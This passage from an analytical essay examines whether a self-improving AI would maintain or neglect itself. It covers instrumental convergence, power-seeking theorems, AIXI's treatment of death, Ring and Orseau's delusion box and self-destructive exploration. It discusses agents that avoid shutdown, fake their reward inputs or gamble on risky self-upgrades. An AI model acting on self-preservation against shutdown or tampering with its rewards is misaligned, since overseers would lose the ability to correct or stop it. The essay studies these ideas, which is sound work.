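This is 10/(1 − 0.9γ) with no upkeep and 8/(1 − 0.99γ) with two units. The two are equal when γ is 20/27, or about 0.74, and neglect yields more only below that. At a factor of 0.9, upkeep yields 73.4 and neglect 52.6. At 0.5, upkeep yields 15.8 and neglect 18.2. A daily factor of 0.74 is a very steep discount, since a point gained ten days from now counts for about a twentieth of a point gained today. Bostrom notes in passing that a very high discount rate strongly discourages an agent from investing in technology. Upkeep is also an investment, because the machine gives up points today to gain points on all the days it would otherwise have missed.

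So the neglect in this example comes from the machine's impatience, not from how much it values improvement. If it valued every point a thousand times as much, all the totals would rise a thousandfold and it would make the same choices. A stronger desire for improvement favours neglect only if the machine wants the improvement soon.

Even a patient machine can look impatient if it has no reason to do upkeep. If its operators will certainly wipe it on Friday evening, it has no reason to do upkeep from Wednesday on. The same is true if its returns fall by more than 26 per cent a day, because falling returns enter the formula exactly as a discount does. Growing returns have the opposite effect, so the recursive self-improvement that makes people worry about neglect gives a patient machine a strong reason to keep backups. If each unit of effort yields half a per cent more than it did the day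 before, the expected gain with two units of upkeep rises from 800 to about 1,584 points. Without upkeep it rises only from 100 to about 105, because the machine seldom lasts long enough to benefit.

### What the machine has to know

These sums apply to a machine that knows the risks. A machine that counts its whole future in full can still neglect upkeep if it misjudges them. If it believes that neglect carries a daily risk of 1 per cent, when the real risk is 10 per cent, it expects 10/0.01 = 1,000 points without upkeep and 800 with it, so it skips the upkeep and gains 100 on average. It can also underestimate how much upkeep helps. If it knows about the 10 per cent risk but thinks that two units of upkeep would reduce it only to 9 per cent, it expects about 89 points with upkeep and 100 without.

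Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* makes this assumption explicit. An agent adopts survival as a strategy only if it understands enough of the wider situation to see that the coffee won't arrive if it stops operating.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, argues that more computing power would not supply such an understanding. A chess program searches only the space its designers defined, and its goal has no meaning outside that space. The program's power plug is not part of any board position, so on this view more searching cannot, by definition, produce a plan to guard it.

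This is right about chess programs, and also about an improver that searches only possible edits to its code and ranks them by test score, because going to the charger is not an edit. But Omohundro's robot, by his definition, chooses among actions in the world. Whether a real improver is more like the code editor or the robot depends on what its builders let it represent and control. If it schedules its own processors and storage and decides when to draw power, upkeep is already among the options it searches. Faster hardware alone would not make a machine that searches only code edits start choosing among actions in the world.

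Another objection is that the idea treats machines too much like animals. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that evolution gave organisms a drive to survive, while properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control. The point about evolution doesn't answer Omohundro and Russell, who derive self-protection from the goal and need no inherited instinct. The point about conditional goals is better, because a machine whose goal is to improve until its operator tells it to stop has no reason, under that goal, to fight the operator. But it still has a reason to keep its battery charged until then.

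### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have objected more generally that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow writes that it would help him to be a billionaire, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have (Goal Realization) from the claim that it is rational to pursue (Goal Pursuit), and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of his own, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

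Premise 1 rules out competing goals for the improver, so the only remaining question is how much upkeep is worth the resources it takes. The calculation for the ten-unit machine shows that the first two units of upkeep are worth pursuing and the next two aren't, although all four would make the machine safer. The objection is a good one against anybody who infers upkeep from the mere fact that survival is useful.

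Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. The argument needs an answer because it relies on the claim that survival promotes an agent's goal. One candidate is raising the probability that the goal is achieved. That fits the coffee robot, which either delivers the cup or doesn't, but it fits an unbounded improvement goal badly, because such a goal is never fully achieved. For an improver that maximises expected value, promoting the goal has to mean raising the expected total. Two units of upkeep then promote the goal over seven days but not over six. An account on which upkeep promotes improvement over any horizon would give the wrong answer for the impatient machine.

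### Thorstad on power-seeking theorems

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that several theorems prove something weaker. One, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Turner's group asked which action is best under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states.

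Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on, which lets it settle in any of three others. In three-quarters of the possible ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states, the 4 goes to a state that requires staying on, so a patient machine stays on. Thorstad accepts that results like this support the idea that machines would keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but he denies that they show machines would disempower humans.

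The weaker result is enough for a machine deciding whether to recharge. Bringing down humanity and going to a charger both pursue an instrumental goal, but going to a charger is far less ambitious, and few designers would want to prevent it.

Some of Thorstad's other objections also count against the neglect argument. He describes a "wise fool problem", in which theorists imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple-minded to respond to reasons against doing so. A machine that can redesign its own mind but can't work out that a flat battery will stop it is also a wise fool, and anyone who predicts neglect has to explain how it could be so capable and still miss this. Thorstad also objects to theorems that assume almost nothing about the designers. Designers can program a self-improving machine to charge automatically at twenty per cent, whether or not the machine sees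 a reason to. Threats are harder to prepare for, because designers can't write a routine for every intruder in advance.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

To test instrumental convergence, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks its desires at random. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how much Sia desires it, and the random draw favours no world over any other. He then asks what a rational Sia would probably choose.

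Gallow proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one keeps Sia alive and the other kills her. With three or more options, an act with a certain result is more often the best, and also more often the worst. It has the full value of that result, high or low, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average that tends to fall in the middle. Gallow sees no reason to think that this favours survival. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

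Defenders of convergence answer that we should count how many of the best plans begin with the same step, rather than compare two complete plans. In the toy case with four states, random rewards favour shutdown over any single rival exactly half the time, but shutdown is the best of the four only a quarter of the time, so the best first move is usually to stay on. The defenders also doubt that Sia's desires should be independent from one world to the next, as they are in Gallow's model, since an agent that likes one outcome will usually like a nearly identical outcome about as much.

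Gallow had found part of this himself. When choices come in sequence, his Sia is biased towards those that lead to more choices later. He denies that this is a bias towards staying alive, and gives a case where it leads her to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she will usually choose to play.

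The case depends on a safe option that leaves Sia alive but with no more decisions to make. Recharging is also safe, but it preserves the later choices that a machine would lose if its battery ran flat, so both biases lead to the same choice in ordinary upkeep. Gallow allows that they may overlap in particular decisions.

His result matters much less here than it does for predicting the behaviour of an AI whose goals are unknown, because premise 1 states the goal. Once the goal, the options and the odds are known, Gallow's own method is to calculate the expected utilities, and for a patient improver they favour upkeep. One of his examples resembles the impatient improver. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to hoard resources or enhance her mind, since that would delay the milk.

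### When something else outweighs survival

Other considerations can outweigh a machine's reason to survive. A patient ten-unit machine has 800 points of expected improvement to lose, so a single upgrade worth more than that would justify the machine's destruction, provided that the points still counted afterwards. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an AI may want power, but not strongly enough to seek humanity's extinction, just as a state may seek power without destroying its competitors.

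Bostrom observes that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so the survival of one particular body need not matter much to them. Suppose a copy on another site would take over within a day if the first machine failed, and the copy's points count in full. A failure would then lose about ten points instead of hundreds. Two units of upkeep would use up two points to save nine per cent of those ten, which is less than one point. The machine would sensibly let its own hardware run down, which would look like neglect to an observer who saw only that hardware, but somebody or something would still have to look after the copy.

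Uncertainty about its goal can give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. Russell proposes machines that try to realise human values but remain uncertain what those values are. Such a machine benefits when a person switches it off, because the person presumably does so to prevent something contrary to those values. A self-improving machine could have a similar uncertainty if its goal were whatever its owners would count as an improvement. It would let them switch it off but would still have good reason to recharge, since running out of power would not be evidence of what they want.

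A machine with a perfectly clear goal can also maintain itself yet ignore a serious threat. Suppose an intruder is about to attack the ten-unit machine, and repelling the attack would take all the effort the machine would otherwise put into three days of improvement. A fully patient machine loses about 24 points by responding and risks 800 by carrying on, so it responds if it puts the chance of destruction above about 3 per cent. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, daily upkeep is still well worthwhile, but the machine values its whole future at only 73.4 points and would lose about 21.5 by defending itself. It therefore ignores the intruder unless it puts the chance of destruction above about 29 per cent.

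## What theorems about ideal learning agents show

The ten-unit machine was given a figure for its own chance of failure. A real machine would have to learn that figure, and some ways of learning it would destroy the machine. Theorists study this problem with ideal agents that have unlimited computing power. Any mistake such an agent makes must come from its goal or its way of learning, so faster hardware would not prevent it.

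### The loop and the ideal agent

These models share a loop. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent acts on its environment, receives an input called a percept, and repeats. Each percept consists of an observation, such as a battery reading, and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards. If it already knows how likely each percept is after each series of actions, it only has to calculate which actions to take. Theorists call this agent AIμ.

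AIXI isn't given a model of its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It weights each program by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. After each percept, it lowers the weight of the programs that predicted something else, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs.

Some of those programs get stuck and never produce another percept, and no general method can find and remove them all. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, for example, the remaining 0.03 is not assigned to any percept.

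### Death as the end of percepts

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this gap as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to, so it never acts again. This fits a machine whose battery runs flat when nobody is there to recharge it.

Theorems about ideal learning agents show that, for an agent that maximises reward, the end of percepts is worth exactly as much as a permanent state that gives zero reward. Nobody has to program that value into the agent, and the agent doesn't need a concept of death, which partly answers the sceptics in the *No Basic AI Drives* thread. An agent can come to care about dying just from summing rewards, provided that its model allows for the percepts to stop.

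But AIμ can also prefer death, depending on the sign of its rewards. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero. For example, a life with a reward of 0.6 per step is better than death, but subtracting 1 from every reward lowers that to −0.4 per step, which makes death the better option.

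Martin and colleagues' theorems suggest that the choice of how to score a self-improving machine matters a great deal, though they do not discuss that choice. Suppose engineers set a standard of capability, and a machine has reached 70 per cent of it. They could score the machine on points gained, which gives 0.7 a day, or on its shortfall from the standard, which gives −0.3 a day. While the machine runs, both scores rank every possible rewrite of itself in the same order. But a machine with a flat battery scores zero under either method, so stopping loses 0.7 a day for a machine scored on points gained and gains 0.3 a day for one scored on shortfall.

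Even if the second machine improved quickly, it would still have a reason to let its battery die. If it halved its shortfall every day and had a discount factor of 0.9, its future would be worth −0.3/(1 − 0.45), or about −0.55, which is worse than nothing. That reason is stronger for a more patient machine. If the shortfall stays at 0.3, the future is worth −3 with a discount factor of 0.9 and −30 with 0.99. Patience had the opposite effect on the ten-unit machine, which counted gains.

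The engineers could correct this by continuing to score the machine after it stops. A stopped machine has no working capability, so it falls short by the whole standard and scores −1 a day, which is worse than running at −0.3. But the machine's own model has to include this rule, because a rule that exists only in the engineers' records doesn't affect its choices.

The problem also affects ordinary agents. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that a game-playing program with negative rewards will try to end the game as quickly as possible. It also notes that a program whose only reward is a point for every step it stays alive can do well at the Atari game *Breakout*.

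Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, and would therefore never improve itself into a superintelligence. They call the proposal tentative and point out that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, because somebody has to give it a way to destroy itself without harming anyone else. The proposal also assumes that the agent can't first find a way to raise its rewards above zero.

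### Whether the gap really means death

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the first step of this argument. They know of no strong reason to think that the gap in an agent's predictions tends to match its chance of dying. Some of the agent's hypotheses may have stopped making predictions, leaving it ignorant about what comes next. They consider an agent that fills the gap with the worst future its history allows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as treating the gap as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 at every step, so the agent is no longer drawn to the gap.

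Assuming the worst doesn't always make an agent careful, though. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the run before the agent gets it. Each reward counts half as much as the one before. If the agent gets nothing after the run ends, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, and an agent that assumes the lowest reward for every step after the run ends still expects 1 a step. By Wyeth and Hutter's definition, always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Neither intelligence nor pessimism guarantees that a machine will have the model it needs to look after itself, which is one where its own end is worse than carrying on.

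### What a survivor learns about its risk

AIμ is given its true chance of dying, while AIXI has to estimate it. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate falls towards zero for as long as AIXI survives, whatever the true risk. Every dangerous environment has a safe version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends the run. Each time AIXI survives a danger, it judges the safe version more likely. It can't learn from its own death, which is the only evidence that could count against the safe version.

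The ten-unit machine without upkeep has a 10 per cent chance of failing each day. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that this figure is right and that otherwise it lives in the safe twin. Each day it survives multiplies those odds by 0.9. After 44 days the two possibilities are about equally likely by the machine's reckoning, and after 100 days it estimates its daily risk at roughly 0.03 per cent, although the real risk is still 10 per cent.

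Only about 1 in 100 machines would last 44 days. This matches the starting odds because surviving shrinks the odds by a factor equal to the chance of surviving that long. A machine that starts with a strong and correct warning will therefore rarely survive long enough to lose it. One that starts out undecided is in more danger. If it starts at even odds, surviving a week lowers its estimate to about 3 per cent, and nearly half of such machines last a week.

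An agent gets this false reassurance only about actions it actually takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so surviving gives it no evidence about jumping, and it may go on believing that the fall would kill it. A machine that recharges every night likewise gets no evidence that recharging is unnecessary. But each week that a machine skips its backups and is lucky enough to suffer no harm, it becomes more confident that it doesn't need them.

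Engineers can prevent this error in a real machine. The proof applies only if the agent's hypotheses include the safe twin, and AIXI's do because its list is so long. A builder can give the machine the battery's measured failure rate and leave out any hypothesis in which the battery can't fail. The builder can also have the machine use the failures it observes in similar machines to estimate its own risk.

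### The delusion box

In these results, rewards come from outside and the agent can't tamper with them. Ring and Orseau (2011) allowed tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before they reach its sensors, such as a way to reprogram the hardware that issues its rewards. They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, then asked what would change if the environment could also rewrite the agent's code.

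| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box | When its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to the maximum | Acts like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show one goal achieved | Fakes those observations | May look for a safe place first |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its inputs | Makes its inputs predictable | Must choose between watching for danger and avoiding errors |
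| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out possible environments | Avoids constant use of it | Protects its code and keeps investigating |

Ring and Orseau show that the reward-seeker starts using the box, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it could earn without the box. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71 per cent.

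A self-improving machine that receives its capability score as an input could alter that input and then, like Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, stop improving. It is unclear whether the hedonistic agent would keep itself alive, but Ring and Orseau describe conditions in which a reward-seeker would.

In the second model, the agent's code is stored in the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An outside computer runs whatever code it finds there. The agent dies when something replaces its code with a program that no longer pursues its goal. Suppose the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box put out zeros. The agent sets its reward to 1 at every step while its own code is intact, and the reward drops to 0 once the simpleton takes over. An agent whose sole task is to preserve its code is scored the same way, so the two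 agents make the same choices if they have the same horizon.

The argument works only if the agent keeps receiving true information about its surroundings alongside the faked reward, since otherwise it couldn't see a threat coming. The argument also covers only an agent that already knows its environment, although Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to end up behaving the same way. They call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments", rather than theorems and proofs.

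A machine like this does its upkeep and repels intruders but gives up improving itself. It may also stop learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, one action makes the environment delete the survival agent's code for one step and then restore it. Once the agent considers such an environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger later disappeared.

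### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeker comes closer to neglecting threats. To make its inputs predictable, it has to replace its sensor data with a sequence of its own, which leaves it unable to see danger. To stay alive, it has to look at the world from time to time, but it will predict much of what it sees wrongly. Looking is therefore a kind of upkeep, and the agent will skip it if it doesn't expect enough correct predictions later to make up for the errors. A machine that measures its improvement by how well it predicts its own inputs could fail in this way if it also controls those inputs.

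Of the four agents, the knowledge-seeking agent is the most similar to one driven to improve, because it values what it learns about its environment. The box is of little use to it. Using the box may confirm that the box exists, but many different environments contain one, and the agent can tell them apart only by observing what is outside the box.

The knowledge-seeker also has to keep its code intact, because a simpleton can't choose informative experiments. But intact code has no value to the agent without discoveries, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it doesn't turn into a survival agent. The threat of death only makes it "somewhat more timorous".

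A small calculation shows where the extra caution comes from. Suppose an agent can run one experiment a day. A safe experiment rules out half of the remaining possibilities. A dangerous one rules out three-quarters, but has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the agent's code right after it gets the result. If the agent cares about what it will know in ten days, ten safe experiments leave about 0.1 per cent of the possibilities open. One dangerous experiment followed by nine safe ones leaves about 5 per cent on average, almost all of it from the cases in which the code is destroyed on the first day. If the agent cares only about what it will know tomorrow, the dangerous experiment is better, because it leaves 25 per cent open rather than 50.

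Whether the score is positive or negative matters here too. Ring and Orseau write the value of knowledge as −ρ(h), and Everitt and colleagues write it as 1 − ρ(h). The two formulas rank histories identically, but the first is never positive. If an agent with that score died in Martin and colleagues' sense, it would score zero, the highest score it could get. In Ring and Orseau's model, the history continues after the agent's code is gone, so the agent gains nothing by dying.

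Another weakness of rewarding improbable observations is that noise is always improbable. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a test of three knowledge-seeking agents in a small grid, where one tile next to the starting point produced random signals. Two of the agents valued unlikely observations, and they stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. The third valued changes in its beliefs about the environment and ignored the tile, because the random signals didn't change those beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likewise finds that agents that value unlikely observations do poorly in environments with chance events, though both kinds of agent learn to act optimally in any computable environment without them. A machine that kept watching a noise source could keep its battery charged and its score rising for years without improving at anything.

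### Curious agents in games

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained game-playing agents on curiosity alone, without points from the game. It also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so the agents had reason to avoid death only if it was boring. They did avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could easily predict.

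Nobody had told these agents to survive, so their survival was a means to something else. But this result depends on the restart, which sends an agent that dies back to a dull first room. A physical machine that burns out doesn't restart, so boredom won't keep it from burning out unless its model gives that outcome a low value.

Another curious agent deliberately stayed near danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports that in the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. One suggested reason is that dangerous situations stay interesting for longer because they are hard to reach and the agent rarely experiences them. Any careful explorer also lacks knowledge of such situations, since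 the things it has never tried include those that might kill it.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Theorists call such environments ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that without something like this assumption, the average reward over many separate runs may differ from what a single agent receives in one long run. A robot on a slow, safe route can keep working indefinitely and eventually earn more than one on a faster, riskier route.

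Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens when mistakes can be permanent. They considered strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to eventually do as well as possible from their current situation. This guarantee does not rule out permanent harm. An agent trapped in a pit with no way out meets it by lying still, because no other action would do better.

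Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call this inability incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. Their theorem applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

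The proof assumes that there is "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. An agent already in heaven would have no reason to try anything else. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to try some plan but tries it only a limited number of times, say twelve.
2. Imagine another environment that matches the real one until the thirteenth try and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could generate this environment, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
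3. The agent never makes the thirteenth try, so it sees the same things and acts in the same way in both environments.
4. In the imagined environment it therefore misses heaven again and again, although heaven is one try away. That breaks the guarantee, so the agent must try the plan without limit.
5. If destruction remains accessible, some plan has at least a small fixed chance of causing it each time. Repeated without limit, that plan will eventually succeed.

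If each try has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

For a machine in an empty building, one of those plans is to stay away from the charger until the battery is flat. An asymptotically optimal improver would eventually carry it out unless it first lost the ability to. It would do so even if it fully expected a bad result, because it can't rule out an environment in which a flat battery leads to endless improvement.

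The theorem doesn't limit how long the disaster takes to happen, and the tries can become so rare that the agent outlives everything its builders care about. It also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it doesn't directly cover a score that can rise without limit. The assumption most open to dispute is that the agent must do well in every computable environment. Engineers who know how batteries work can exclude environments in which running flat leads to heaven, and then step 2 fails. But they can't do this for everything. A machine that designs new chips, for example, often won't know whether an untested voltage will speed up a processor or melt it, and observations from a safe distance may not settle which.

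Cohen and colleagues argue that the difficulty is fundamental and won't disappear as AI advances. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from somewhere high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### When an agent stops exploring

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Depending on its starting beliefs and what it has seen, it may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected reward. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown moment, then a reward of 1 at every step after that. The agent believes there is a 1/2 chance that the moment never comes and a 1/4 chance that it has already come. Its discount factor is 0.9.

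With values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, never exploring is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 at once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the moment will never come is then 102/103. One more try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should settle for action 0, which means it won't find out if the moment comes at step 150.

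The agent in this example stops exploring because each failed try gives up a reward of 1/2. Nothing in the example can kill it, and adding a risk of destruction would usually make it stop sooner. A Bayesian improver would therefore be less likely than an asymptotically optimal one to wreck itself, but it might also settle for a mediocre way of improving and never look for a better one. How much it explores depends on its starting beliefs, and the theory doesn't establish which beliefs are right.

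### Letting someone else take the risk

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and learns from what the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The chance falls to zero because an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite amount of information from its mentor, so it eventually expects to learn too little to hand over control.

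They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares held dispensers that gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, and each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

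The comparison gave Mentee a large advantage, since only its mentor could see the traps. Its success against the mentor is more informative, because it learned to seek out rewards that the mentor found only by chance. The proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because Mentee may still destroy itself while it is not exploring if it wrongly generalises from what it has seen.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, set a stricter standard, objecting that asymptotic optimality counts an agent in a hopeless trap as a success. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why a better guarantee is hard to get. An agent faces two untried actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent can't work out which is which, however intelligent it is.

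Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike anything it has seen before. They prove that its average loss per step, compared with a mentor who starts from the same place, falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Early mistakes count in full, so the agent can't meet this standard by getting trapped and then making no further mistakes.

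The guarantee takes effect slowly. Ignoring constants, the number of requests over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 requests with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

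The related *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a guarantee about the total chance of catastrophe, while some earlier results show only that the average chance per step goes to zero. The difference matters for any machine meant to run for years. If the risk is 1/2 on the second day, 1/3 on the third, 1/4 on the fourth and so on, the average daily risk falls to zero, but the chance of surviving through day N is only 1/N.

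### Exploring from a safe place

A machine in an empty building may have no mentor to ask. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that an agent can, with high probability, avoid every unsafe state by moving only through states it has certified as safe. The proof assumes that the agent starts from a set of states already known to be safe, and that there is a limit on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next. For a mobile machine, the first safe area might be the floor around its charger. Suppose safety has to stay at 3 or above, the agent is confident that its present state scores at least 5, and the score can fall by at most 2 for each metre it moves. The agent can then certify everything within one metre, move there, take new measurements and extend the safe area again.

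*Learning to Undo* (2025) describes two other methods for limiting the damage. One penalises unsafe actions before they cause harm, and the other uses optimistic estimates of what the agent might learn but pessimistic estimates of danger. The paper also proposes rolling back poor decisions. Rollback can undo a bad software update if enough of the system still works to restore the old version, but it can't repair a burnt-out processor.

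An agent could also do nothing when it is unsure. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can either act, with no limit on how much it might lose, or abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. He proves that if every situation is far from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be better than abstaining. In this model, abstaining is always safe, but a self-improving machine uses power while it waits and will eventually drain its battery. Its cautious choice has to be an action it already knows to be safe, such as going back to the charger.

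## What the lack of an upper limit does

A machine driven to improve itself without limit can plan far ahead, know its risks exactly and recharge every night, and still take gambles that eventually destroy it. If it improves itself in order to do a job, it can also spend its whole life preparing and never start the job. A machine must survive in order to improve, but that prevents neither failure, because another gamble or more preparation is always better than stopping.

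### An upgrade that triples or destroys

Suppose an upgrade triples a machine's capability with probability 1/2 and otherwise destroys the machine. The machine values each outcome in proportion to its final capability, so destruction counts as zero. If its present capability is 1, refusing the upgrade is worth 1 and accepting is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 on average, so it accepts. If it survives and gets the same offer again, accepting is again worth 1.5 times its current capability.

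| Upgrades accepted | Capability if it survives | Chance of survival | Expected capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 1 in 32 | about 7.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 in 1,024 | about 57.7 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1 in a million | about 3,325 |

If 1,024 machines each took ten upgrades, we would expect one to become enormously capable and the other 1,023 to be wrecked, so none would be close to the average capability of 57.7.

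This machine values its survival. After nine upgrades it has a capability of 19,683, and it would give up as much as a tenth of that to remove a 10 per cent chance that an intruder destroys it. But it then stakes all its capability on the tenth upgrade. The ten-unit machine neglected its upkeep only when it was impatient, whereas this one accepts every offer even when it plans ahead. Working backwards from the end, it finds that the last offer multiplies its capability by 1.5 on average, and the last two together multiply it by 2.25, so it never has a reason to refuse.

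The odds needn't be so extreme. If the alternative is to stay as it is, a machine of this kind accepts any upgrade for which the chance of survival multiplied by the factor by which capability grows is more than 1. It would accept an upgrade that adds 2 per cent to capability and carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, because 0.99 × 1.02 is about 1.01. After 69 of these upgrades, the machine has about a one in two chance of still running, and if it is, it is nearly four times as capable. An engineer who reviewed the upgrades one at a time might approve them all, because the risk from each is small.

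### St Petersburg and the devil's tickets

The gamble resembles the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and pays the player £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 if it happens on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds £1 to the expected prize, since ½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and ⅛ × 8 all equal 1, and the number of possible results is infinite. A player who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play, although three games in four pay £4 or less. The machine is worse off than the player, because the toss that ends its game also takes away everything it has won.

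*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version with much smaller risks. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night. Each swap looked worthwhile, but 693 of them are enough to halve the chance of getting any extra life.

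Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features. It may be reckless, preferring a chance of a large enough gain, however small the chance, to any sure thing. It may be timid, so that in some cases no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. If it is neither, it must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A machine that ranked its options this way could end up like Omohundro's traveller, who drives in circles.

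A machine that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any sure gain there is some possible gain worth more than a million times as much, and the machine prefers a one-in-a-million chance of that larger gain to the sure one. This follows from Premise 2 and the maximising of expected value, without any separate preference for risk.

Making the machine timid has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas start with a plan that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. They change it so that, if it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case. This looks much better. They repeat the change, each time multiplying the large number by ten and subtracting one from the small number. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone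 who accepts each change as an improvement has to prefer the final plan to the first, but a timid ranking may not place it higher.

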